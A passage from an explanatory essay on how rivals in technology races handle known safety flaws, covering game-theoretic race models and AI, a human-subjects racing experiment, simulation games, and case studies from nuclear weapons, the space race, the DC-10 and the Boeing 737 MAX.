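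The jumps are sudden partly because the model gives states few options and assumes they know the exact risk. Real decision-makers would probably change course less abruptly. When the model has several equilibria, the calculation also uses the least dangerous one. But the basic mechanism requires only that someone is holding back because of the danger. Companies already sell AI assistants that are open to prompt injection, so a partial defence makes those products safer. It could still raise the total risk if a company responded by giving its assistant access to bank accounts, which it had previously withheld.

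### What rivals know about the gap

Stafford and colleagues assume that both states know who is ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when they may not know. It limits the Armstrong model to two states and adds luck, so that a higher score makes winning more likely but no longer certain.

A parameter called decisiveness, written m, determines how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. In most cases, races become more dangerous as m rises, because a small cut in safety produces a larger increase in the chance of winning.

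If two states learn each other's capabilities and find that they are far apart, they compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. If they find that they are close, both cut safety sharply, since a small sacrifice of safety may decide the race. When capabilities stay private, the weaker states take greater risks, as in the Armstrong model.

Public information about capabilities is safer than private information, where each state knows only its own capability, unless the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, private information becomes safer when decisiveness (m) exceeds 6. States that do not know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

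In the 2013 model, public information is more dangerous at high enmity because the best performer always wins, which is equivalent to setting m to infinity. Two closely matched states then each have a strong incentive to take slightly fewer precautions than the other. Once luck matters, the same small cut in precautions improves a state's chance of winning much less, so states that know they are close quickly restore their precautions. States with private information respond more slowly because they do not know whether the race is close.

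Rapid turnover at the top of Epoch AI's index suggests that small leads in AI seldom decide who wins. If so, the AI race is not very decisive at present, and openness about capabilities should make it safer. That would change if companies or governments believed that one more breakthrough would decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive in their final stages and in well-established fields, where progress is more predictable.

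They also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. Several AI companies can deploy at once, and the one in second place can also cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, the safety level in the earlier two-team example falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and the probability of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%. A state's own precautions still slow it down just as much, but when it wins, half of its safety depends on its rival's precautions.

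Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal to discourage the United States, but the American government believed it was behind and hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race. These cases fit the model, but a fast build-up is not by itself evidence that anyone knowingly deployed a weapon with a safety flaw.

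### An experiment with human competitors

In these models, states calculate their best choices, which people may not do. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to act as companies racing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis, published in July 2026, covers 338 participants, who played in pairs.

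In each round, both participants chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. Whoever had advanced furthest received 100 points, worth £2, and participants who tied shared them.

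Each Unsafe choice increased a participant's risk of a setback, which would make them lose everything they had earned in the race. Someone who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and someone who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Only a participant who won or tied could have a setback, and it did not hurt the rival.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected participants to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and each person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, where the figure was 64%.

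The prize may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move is enough to win. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises expected earnings from 59 points to 99. So a little Unsafe play is very profitable at all three risk levels.

After these null results, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants tended to play Unsafe after a rival did. In the fullest version of the analysis, for a participant who had just played Safe and whose position in the race was average, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move (coefficient 0.607). If that participant would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, the probability rises to about 65%.

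The size of this effect depends on how it is estimated. Simpler analyses put the multiple at about 2.3 or 2.4. The type of regression the researchers preregistered gives only 1.3, with a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. That regression accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, so part of the larger figure may reflect differences between pairs rather than one participant reacting to the other.

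The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the fullest analysis, each further step behind raises the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third after a round in which both participants played Safe. The p-value is 0.048, but it rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round move. After a round in which the participant played Unsafe, the estimates show those who were ahead as slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. Simpler analyses that average over all these situations also point weakly in that direction.

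The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of habit, because participants mostly fell behind by playing Safe more often than their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next. Their simulation, in which copying a rival's last move can succeed, reproduces the broad differences between the groups. But they designed it after seeing the results, so it is a possible explanation, not an independent test.

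Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so the results don't show how often the same people would have chosen the faster, better-paid option without one. The risk also fell only on the participant who took it, so the experiment didn't test whether a leader would hurry to prevent a rival's disaster, or whether people would neglect harm to others. Participants who were losing had little reason to be careful, since a setback could hurt them only if they caught up.

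### Simulation games

More elaborate games let players negotiate, spy and threaten as well as choose a speed. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total. An independent specialist then asked the three senior facilitators structured questions about what they had seen.

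The facilitators report that the companies generally fell into a race and emphasised safety to governments, but often gave it low priority internally. Companies tended to side with their own country. The losing side often took military action to stop the winner from deploying, so a laggard may be dangerous even if it cannot win by cutting corners. The models of Stafford and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out military action.

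These findings rest on the facilitators' recollections, and the game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Its designers also built it around a race, so the fact that players raced is weak evidence that real companies would. The gap between what players told governments and what they did internally is more informative, since the players chose that themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that there was often no single winner because several teams reached the most powerful AI at the same time.

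## What did the nuclear arms race do with flaws it knew about?

During the Cold War, officials had to weigh the risk of accidents against the threat from a nuclear-armed rival. Some of the American records are now public. The fullest account is *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by a panel of three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, published by the House Armed Services Committee. The panel put its findings on individual weapons in a separate classified section.

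The panel credited the armed forces with a good record. No American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and none had scattered plutonium since 1968. But it complained that serious problems had received no attention for years, although officials had known of them for at least a decade.

### Why the W88 has the more dangerous explosive

In a nuclear warhead, chemical explosive surrounds a plutonium core and crushes it to start the nuclear reaction. If a crash or fire sets off the explosive, a nuclear explosion is unlikely, but the blast turns the plutonium into dust fine enough to breathe in. According to the Drell panel, one typical warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres this way, compared with about one square kilometre if the explosive only burned.

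Insensitive high explosive makes such an accident much less likely. Conventional explosive can detonate when it hits something at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive kind needs an impact at 1,200 miles per hour or more. But it holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it has to be larger and heavier.

The W88 is a warhead for the US Navy's submarine-launched Trident II missile. Its designers chose conventional explosive in 1983, although a safer kind had been in the arsenal for four years. In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee had strongly recommended that all future nuclear weapons use the safer explosive. A 1983 understanding between the Defense and Energy Departments, which share responsibility for nuclear weapons, also called for it in new weapons unless design and operational requirements ruled it out.

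The missile's layout added to the danger. To fit three rocket stages into a submarine's launch tube, its designers placed the warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor, whose propellant can detonate. The Navy also loaded missiles onto submarines with the warheads already attached. If a crew dropped a missile, the motor might explode and drive fragments into the warheads from the side.

The Navy wanted the missile to reach its maximum range with a full load of eight W88s. The panel listed three ways to pay for the safer explosive, any one of which would have been enough:

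- a modest cut in the power of each warhead
- about 10% less range
- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight

The last option meant that each submarine, with its 24 missiles, would carry 168 warheads instead of 192. Less range meant reaching fewer targets or patrolling a smaller area of ocean, where an enemy could find the submarine more easily. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4%.

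These requirements arose partly because the Navy wanted to destroy Soviet missile silos and underground command centres from waters far from Soviet territory. John Harvey, a Stanford physicist who studied the missile with Stefan Michalowski, explained this aim through the Stanford University News Service. The missile needed heavy warheads and a range of at least 4,100 nautical miles, but it had to fit in a launch tube whose size was already fixed.

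But the Air Force faced the same enemy and chose differently. Its MX missile entered service in 1986 with a warhead that used insensitive explosive. Kidder's July 1991 report to Congress, *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, graded every American warhead from A to D for its safety features, and gave the MX warhead an A and the Navy's W88 a C. The Soviet threat cannot explain that difference by itself. The launch tube explains some of it, because the Navy had less room for a bulkier warhead. The rest comes from the Navy's decision to require eight warheads at full range.

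Competition between Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design American nuclear warheads, may also have worked against the safer design. Both proposed designs for the W88, and Livermore's was safer because it used insensitive explosive. According to *Nuclear Weapons at Sea* (2023), on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the Navy picked Los Alamos mainly because it was willing to use conventional explosive, which is lighter. Because the source is a blog, this claim carries less weight than the panel's findings.

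### How much did the Navy know?

The people who chose the explosive in 1983 knew it was the less safe kind. The Drell panel reports their technical judgement that, for a submarine missile, the safer kind's advantage was minor "to the point of insignificance". Their reason was that the Navy handled its missiles at isolated bases.

Later calculations cast doubt on estimates of this kind. Until the late 1980s, computers could model an accidental detonation only in two dimensions. Faster machines then made three-dimensional calculations possible, which showed that the older models were inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed. So in 1983 the Navy knew that a safer explosive existed for the W88, but it may have underestimated how much safety it was giving up by not using it.

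From 1990 on, the U.S. government kept the W88 nuclear warhead in service with a defect that it had heard about and considered acceptable. Energy Department investigators had concluded that a propellant fire could make a W88 scatter radioactive debris or even detonate, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). Defense Secretary Dick Cheney replied that the W88 was safe "when properly and safely deployed" and met all current standards.

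### What the review changed

The panel saw an unusual chance to redesign the missile. The government had shut the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores, because of safety and environmental problems. The Navy had only enough warheads for its first two submarines with the new missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trident Subs May Lack Warheads* (1990). Since production had already stopped, a redesign would have caused less delay than usual. The panel asked for a policy review to decide whether to continue or redesign.

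Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, then estimated that the options would cost between $1.8 billion and $5 billion and cause a delay of two to five years. A safer propellant in the third stage would have shrunk the submarines' patrol area by 8% to 13%, but removing one of the eight warheads from each missile would have restored all the lost range. Redesigned warheads would have been 10% to 20% less able to destroy hardened targets. They judged these operational effects minor, especially since arms reductions were likely to remove some of the warheads from each missile anyway.

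The danger to the public was also smaller than the term "nuclear accident" might suggest. Harvey and Michalowski estimated that a release of 10 kilograms of plutonium at either of the two Trident bases would cause between 20 and 3,000 additional cancer deaths over 30 years, compared with about 750 from natural radiation in the same area and period. They expected the clean-up and the political reaction to do more damage, and thought a serious accident could end the Trident programme. This gave the Navy a reason of its own to fix the flaw, much as liability does for a company.

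The Navy changed its procedure instead of the warhead. Crews began attaching the warheads only after the missile was in its launch tube, so, as Kidder explains, an explosion during loading could no longer set them off. He adds that the older Trident I missile, which the Navy had deployed in far greater numbers, had the same combination of conventional explosive and detonable propellant.

Nobody then replaced the explosive. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 brief from the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, reported that neither the services nor the two departments thought a safer replacement worthwhile. Drell himself had concluded by then that design changes would do too much harm to reliability, arms control and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. New warheads would have required nuclear tests at a time when many governments wanted to ban testing. Kidder estimated that perhaps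 10 to 20 tests would be needed for all the Minuteman and Trident warheads. When the conventional explosive in the W88 needed renewal, officials decided in 2014 to replace it with new conventional explosive.

The flaw remained after the arms race that was supposed to justify it had ended, which shows that the end of a rivalry is not enough to get a flaw fixed. The failure to fix it later does not prove that the Soviet threat was unimportant in 1983, because the new loading procedure had removed much of the danger and so much of the reason for an expensive repair. The Soviet Union collapsed a year after the missile entered service, so the extra range came too late to matter much against it, although the Navy could not have known that in 1983.

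### Sixteen years of warnings about the SRAM-A

American bombers parked near the runway, ready to take off at short notice, carried a nuclear missile called the short-range attack missile, or SRAM-A. Its warhead, the W69, lacked both insensitive explosive and modern protection against electrical faults, and Kidder gave it a D for safety. A fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a parked bomber, might have scattered the warhead's plutonium. The Drell panel did not rule out a nuclear detonation.

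The panel called the missing electrical protection "relatively simple and inexpensive", and Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of warheads, had developed it by 1972. The system isolates the firing circuit behind two switches called strong links. One closes only when an operator enters a specific code, and the other only when it detects the motion of the weapon's normal flight. In an accident, each has less than one chance in a thousand of letting current through. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million, the limit that the Defense Department set for accidents in 1968. A third component, the weak link, breaks at a lower temperature than the switches, so a fire disables the weapon before the switches fail. Yet at the start of 1990, only about half of the arsenal had the system.

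Warnings about the SRAM-A began in 1974. That year, two Sandia engineers pressed for changes to older weapons and met resistance from their own managers before taking the matter to Washington. Some managers feared that a retrofit would mean admitting the laboratory had been wrong about safety for years. They also preferred to spend research money on new weapons, which would eventually replace the old ones.

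In the following years a bomber on alert caught fire on the ground. The fire could have caused a massive release of radiation if the wind had blown in another direction, according to The War Zone's *B-52s Would Have Nuked Their Way Through Soviet Air Defenses*. In 1985 a presidential task group found it "distressing" that modifications to make the arsenal safer began only in 1984, although the technical means had existed since 1973.

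The decision reached the top of the government at the end of the 1980s. James Watkins, the Energy Secretary, insisted that a safety report to President Bush include the laboratory directors' concerns about the missile, and officials briefed the President in January 1990. The Air Force held that the weapon was safe, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved changes to its handling after a review the previous summer. The Roanoke Times (1990), carrying a Washington Post story, reports that when asked about warhead safety at a Senate hearing in May, the directors of all three weapons laboratories recommended taking the missile off alert, which seemed to surprise the Energy and Defense departments. John Nuckolls, the Livermore director, put the odds of an accident at much less than one in 100.

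Cheney took the missile off alert bombers in June 1990, within weeks of the hearing. The panel thought this was only a partial solution, because the Air Force kept the missiles in reserve and would have reloaded them in a crisis, when crews would be under the greatest stress.

The Soviet threat explains why armed bombers stood ready, but it explains less well why the flaw went unrepaired for sixteen years. The programme for improving older weapons had a limited budget, and producing new ones took priority. The Air Force was also waiting for a new missile, the SRAM II. In 1989 officials did not expect it to replace the old one completely before 1998, partly because of the budget. President Bush cancelled the SRAM II programme, whose cost the Los Angeles Times (1991) put at $2.2 billion, in September 1991.

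The Drell panel also blamed how the departments organised their safety reviews. An officer from the service that used a weapon always chaired the groups that examined it, and most members usually reported to that service, so a critical finding could harm their careers. At the Energy Department, the senior post for nuclear weapons had been vacant or filled by an acting official for more than three years.

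The timing of the 1990 decision fits two explanations. Publicity made it harder to keep the missile on alert, and the end of the Cold War meant that less would be lost by withdrawing it. The two happened so close together that the dates alone are not enough to distinguish between the explanations.

### Locks that might delay firing

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until its operator enters a code. Higher command sends the code only when it wants the weapon ready for use. Without the lock, a rogue officer or a thief might be able to set off the weapon. The armed forces objected that the lock could also stop them from firing when ordered to, for example if an attack cut their communications before the code arrived.

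President Eisenhower had earlier given more weight to that second danger. He authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons on their own if the Soviet Union invaded and they could not reach him. Stafford and colleagues cite this as a tradeoff he understood, since he worried that somebody might do "something foolish down the chain of command". President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe in 1962, but they spread slowly, and engineers were still fitting modern ones to older bombs in the late 1980s.

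The Navy's submarine missiles remained an exception. Crews were not allowed to launch them without an outside order, but they were physically able to do so without an outside code. The Drell panel was satisfied with the locks on Air Force missiles and bombs. It also praised the Navy's care aboard its submarines, but suggested that the government examine whether the Navy's arrangement was still suitable.

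The downside of this fix depends on the rival more than it did in the case of the SRAM-A. A delay in firing matters little unless an enemy might strike first and destroy the means of sending the code. Yet the Air Force and the Navy faced the same enemy and came to different arrangements. The Navy had a practical reason, because a submerged submarine is harder to contact than an air base. It also had a tradition of leaving captains in control of their ships, and it is hard to judge from outside how much each reason mattered.

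### When the safer choice won

In 1961 the United States began keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all hours, so that a surprise attack could not destroy all of them on the ground. Several accidents followed. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule, Greenland, and the government ended the practice that year. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) calls the crash the final straw. The rivalry had not eased, but the United States had by then built up missiles in silos and submarines that could survive an attack, so it gave up less by keeping its bombers on the ground.

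Safety concerns also delayed the return of an old bomb, the B53, in 1987. The military wanted it on alert aircraft because it could threaten deeply buried Soviet targets. But the Nuclear Weapons Council, a body of senior officials from both departments, planned to keep it off those aircraft until the Air Force had finished a safety review, according to the Nuclear Information Project.

The quickest repair in the panel's report was to the W79, a type of nuclear artillery shell. Early in 1988, Energy Department investigators discovered that it could burst open if struck hard in a sensitive spot. The departments modified the shells so promptly that the panel presented their response as an example to follow.

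None of these decisions, including the Navy's new loading procedure and Cheney's order on the SRAM-A, required a new weapon. The Air Force stopped flying armed patrols and left a bomb off its aircraft, and the Army gave up some shells for modification. During the arms race, officials were more willing to change how they used a dangerous weapon than to replace it with one that was heavier, more expensive or slower to arrive.

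### The fear that the atmosphere would burn

The first major safety question of the nuclear age concerned a possible flaw rather than a known one. At a secret meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans and destroy all complex life. No redesign of the bomb could have removed such a flaw, so the physicists had to find out whether it existed.

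Manhattan Project physicists concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The reaction could spread only if each burning region released enough energy to ignite the next. In air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, the gas would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. Teller's original estimate was flawed. But the Los Alamos physicists who set out the argument in a postwar report still recommended more work, because the reasoning was complicated and rested on few measurements.

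Some doubt therefore remained at the time of the first test in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Toby Ord's account, write that the physicists stayed worried until then, and that the work continued partly because of fear of a German bomb. The danger was not a known, unresolved flaw in the sense used here, because the people in charge had examined it and had good grounds to think it absent. They accepted a small remaining risk that the calculation was wrong.

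The W88 shows why that kind of risk deserves attention. Its designers also had the support of expert judgement in 1983, and calculations on better computers later raised the estimated danger of some warheads in the arsenal. A mistake about the W88 would have contaminated a district. The Los Alamos argument had a sounder basis in general physics, but a mistake in it would have killed everyone.

### The Soviet side

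The Soviet Union had no independent legislature to commission a public review of its weapons, and the evidence about its decisions is much thinner. The best-known Soviet case is the K-19, the country's first nuclear submarine with ballistic missiles. In July 1961 one of its reactors lost its coolant at sea. The submarine had no installed backup cooling system, so the crew improvised one in a highly radioactive compartment, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks.

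The accident and the lack of a backup system are well established. The claim that naval leaders knew about the defects and rushed the submarine into service to catch up with the United States depends largely on recollections made public decades later, some by officers with reputations to defend. Without documents from the time, nobody can say with confidence who had heard about the danger or how long adding a backup system would have delayed the submarine.

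Stafford and colleagues note that Soviet biological weapons laboratories also let pathogens escape several times. After the first escape, the people running the programme had reason to know that their containment could fail, but they may not have known about the particular defects behind the later escapes. The role of competition is also doubtful, because the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, although some Soviet officials may have believed that it had kept a secret programme.

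In the case of the K-19, the Soviet Union looks like the capable and hostile laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, a competitor that takes a risk because it expects to lose by waiting. But the detailed evidence comes almost entirely from the United States, which was ahead for much of the race, so the nuclear record is not enough to determine whether the side that was behind cut more corners.

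## What did the space race and aircraft makers do with flaws they knew about?

Both sides of the race to the Moon lost crew members in early 1967. A fire killed three American astronauts during a launch-pad rehearsal on 27 January, and a Soviet cosmonaut died on 24 April when his parachutes failed. Inquiries, diaries and recordings survive from both countries, so the two accidents allow a fairer comparison than the nuclear record does. The DC-10 and the Boeing 737 MAX show how aircraft makers handled dangers they knew about while competing for customers.

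### Apollo 1 and the danger of pure oxygen

Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch planned for the following month. Their sealed cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure, so a fire had more than five times as much oxygen as it would have had in ordinary air. An electrical arc probably started the fire, which used up the cabin's oxygen in about 25 seconds, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968). Toxic gases killed the crew. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to open, and because it opened inwards, the rising pressure held it shut.

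Specialists had warned about oxygen fires for years before the Apollo 1 fire. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* describes a 1964 survey for NASA in which Emmanuel Roth warned that natural fabrics and most synthetic ones would burn violently in the cabin. That same year Frank Hendel, a scientist at the spacecraft's builder, North American Aviation, wrote that the danger was especially great on the launch pad and that no existing method could fight such a fire. Oxygen fires broke out at test sites in 1964, 1965 and 1966. Joseph Shea, the manager of the Apollo spacecraft programme, received a letter about the spacecraft's fire hazard in September 1966, according to a list of sources from NASA. He replied on 5 December, less than eight weeks before the fire.

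Yet Shea had thought of sitting in the cabin with the crew during the test, according to American Spacecraft's *Tragedy and Recovery*. He would hardly have considered it if he had expected a fire. NASA's review board found in its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* that none of the organisations responsible had identified the test as hazardous, and that no fire or medical team was standing by. NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without such a disaster, and officials believed they had removed every source of ignition. Kurt Debus, who ran the Kennedy Space Center, told Congress that his staff had considered a fire but "had no concept of the possible viciousness of this fire". The people in charge knew that oxygen feeds fires and that the cabin held flammable material, but they misjudged the danger of combining them.

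The hatch's designers, by contrast, had weighed the alternatives. A quick-opening hatch might open by accident in space, and Grissom had already lost a Mercury capsule when its hatch blew off too early. NASA left out a fire extinguishing system partly because some types gave off toxic fumes. These choices exchanged one danger for another, and there is little sign that either was made to save time. North American planned to fit a new hatch to later spacecraft. The astronauts had asked for one, but mainly to make spacewalks and leaving the capsule easier.

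The improvements NASA postponed show schedule pressure more clearly. In November 1967, NASA's administrator, James Webb, testified that the redesigned capsule used some knowledge that NASA already had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was the removal of flammable material. His testimony is the closest the record comes to an admission that NASA put off a known improvement to save time, but he gave it ten months after the fire and did not say who had made that choice or what danger they had in mind.

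The spacecraft was also unfinished when North American delivered it in August 1966, with 113 significant engineering orders outstanding, and 623 more followed. Senator William Fulbright blamed the accident on the goal of landing on the Moon by 1970, which President Kennedy had set in 1961 in response to Soviet successes. The Senate committee defended the date as a management tool but insisted that safety should come first.

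In January 1968, the committee estimated that fixing the spacecraft would delay the first crewed flight by 17 or 18 months. NASA's cost estimate for the whole programme rose by $472 million, or about 2%, mostly because the launches were spread over a longer period. American astronauts still reached the Moon in July 1969. The schedule had more slack than its managers had assumed, though they could not have been sure of that in 1966.

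### Soyuz 1 and the test flight that nobody made

The historian Asif Siddiqi's *Fifty years later*, published in The Space Review, reconstructs the Soviet accident from mission recordings, diaries and memoirs. The plan for the first crewed mission of the new Soyuz spacecraft was ambitious. Vladimir Komarov would launch alone, three more cosmonauts would follow a day later, and the two ships would dock so that two of the three could transfer to his.

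All three uncrewed flights had failed. In November 1966 a capsule was lost during its return to Earth. In December a launch was aborted, and the rocket exploded and destroyed its pad. In February 1967 a capsule came back with a hole in its heat shield and sank to the bottom of a lake.

Most of the design bureau's designers and engineers then recommended going straight to a crewed mission instead of flying another uncrewed test. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief, objected that the improved heat shield needed more testing. He and at least two other senior men opposed the launch at different stages but were outvoted. On 14 April, nine days before the launch, technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft, according to The Space Review. The next day Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary that he lacked confidence in the mission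 but saw "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object to the launch".

The Soviet Union hurried in large part because the Americans were ahead. It had not flown a crew since March 1965, while NASA had flown ten Gemini missions. Pressure also came from the approach of May Day, the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution in 1967 and, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*, a summit of Soviet-bloc leaders. Kamanin had told Warsaw Radio in March that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo crew and that his own country was in no hurry. Vasilii Mishin, who headed the bureau, complained in 1990 of constant pressure from officials but denied that it had led his deputies into errors. He had a reputation to protect, but the evidence partly supports him on the fault that killed Komarov.

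That fault lay in the parachute container, and nobody had reported it. During the descent, a lid came off and exposed the inside of the container to thin air, while the cabin around it stayed at sea-level pressure. The pressure difference probably squeezed the container and jammed the main parachute inside, though some engineers later attributed the jam to a manufacturing error that had left the inside of the container rough and sticky. The backup parachute then tangled with a small one that was still attached, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres per hour. According to The Space Review, even the men who opposed the launch had never considered that the parachutes might fail.

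The uncrewed flights could not have exposed the pressure problem. One capsule was destroyed before it needed a parachute, one never left the ground, and the hole in the third let the pressures equalise. At least four drop tests had also failed to reveal it. Siddiqi points out that on either explanation the second Soyuz had the same defect, and its crew would almost certainly have died too. Another uncrewed flight with an undamaged capsule would therefore probably have revealed the fault. The officials who skipped that flight were unaware of the fault, but they knew they were going ahead without a successful test.

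The book *Starman*, by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, tells a more dramatic version of the story that has spread widely. It claims that Yuri Gagarin and senior technicians found 203 structural problems and that Gagarin argued for postponement in a ten-page memo. IFLScience's *The Man Who Fell From Space* repeats the figure but calls the claims heavily disputed. Wolchover's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* (2011) explains that the book's new claims depend on one former KGB officer, whose account nobody had verified and whom Doran and Bizony may never have interviewed. Siddiqi's rebuttal, which Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov* reproduces, does not address the memo. Whether or not the memo existed, the failed flights, recorded anomalies and overruled objections are enough to show that officials flew an unready spacecraft.

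An investigating panel identified the probable cause by 20 June. Engineers made the container larger and conical, polished its inner walls, and added a system to release the small parachute in an emergency. Soviet crews flew again in October 1968, the same month as the first crewed Apollo mission. The two accidents delayed both countries by similar amounts, so neither could take much advantage of the other's setback.

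### The DC-10 cargo door

McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 and Lockheed's TriStar, both three-engined, wide-bodied airliners, competed for many of the same orders in the early 1970s. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, so the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against the latches. If a door burst open in flight, the hold lost pressure at once, and the cabin floor above could collapse onto the control cables.

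A DC-10 door blew off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered McDonnell Douglas to correct the problem. On 12 June 1972, another door burst open on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, a ground worker had forced the handle shut and bent a tube in the latching mechanism, which made the door appear locked. The pilots landed the plane, and nobody died.

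The FAA's western office began preparing an airworthiness directive, an order that legally requires owners to modify their aircraft by a set date, but it never took effect. RealClearHistory's *Design Disaster That Doomed Turkish Air 981* (2019) reports that the head of the FAA spoke to the president of the Douglas division and agreed that a far-reaching order was unnecessary. The company would instead send airlines service bulletins, which recommended repairs but had no legal force, an arrangement that became known as the gentleman's agreement. American accident investigators had also asked for protection of the cabin floor, but that did not become a requirement either, according to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*.

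Fifteen days after the Windsor accident, Dan Applegate wrote a memo to his supervisor at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage and doors. Applegate, Convair's director of product engineering, thought it inevitable that doors would come open again over the next twenty years, and he expected this to destroy the aircraft in most cases. By itself, the memo shows only what people at Convair knew, although it is often cited as proof that McDonnell Douglas knew the danger. The stronger evidence is that both the manufacturer and the FAA already knew about the failures of 1970 and 1972.

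On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost a cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Five weeks later, a group from the FAA met Turkish aviation officials, who repeatedly asked why the agency had handled the door changes informally. The State Department cable *Visit of FAA DC-10 Experts* (1974) reports that the Americans conceded that, in retrospect, the FAA should have made the changes compulsory.

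The FAA now ordered changes to the DC-10's doors. *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (FAA, 1975), as amended, aimed to stop badly secured doors from opening in flight. FAA (1974) required airlines to follow McDonnell Douglas bulletins dated between 12 April and 6 May, which covered door markings, latch wiring and, on some models, a window for checking the door. The company produced these bulletins in about nine weeks, after almost 21 months in which airlines could treat the Windsor changes as optional.

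Repairs of this kind cost little compared with the price of an airliner, so expense is unlikely to explain the delay. Concern about publicity is a better explanation. *DC-10 Case* argues that a mandatory order would have helped Lockheed by drawing attention to the problem, and notes that the FAA had a duty to promote the aviation industry as well as to keep it safe. This account of the motive is plausible, but it is a later interpretation. A manufacturer without a rival would also have disliked a public order against its new aircraft, although it would have had fewer sales to lose.

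### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling airliner, in December 2010. Boeing answered the following year with the 737 MAX, an existing design with new engines. Developing a new aircraft would have taken longer and required airlines to retrain their pilots. The larger engines affected how the MAX handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In the version that entered service, a false reading from a single sensor could trigger it.

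The fullest inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX came from the US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) states that the committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it represents the view of one party's investigators. The report names five causes, and Security Management's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX* lists production pressure first.

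In 2011, Boeing agreed in a contract with Southwest Airlines to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, according to the committee's findings as AirInsight quotes them. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to avoid simulator training, which could have taught pilots to recognise an MCAS malfunction even though it would not have repaired the system.

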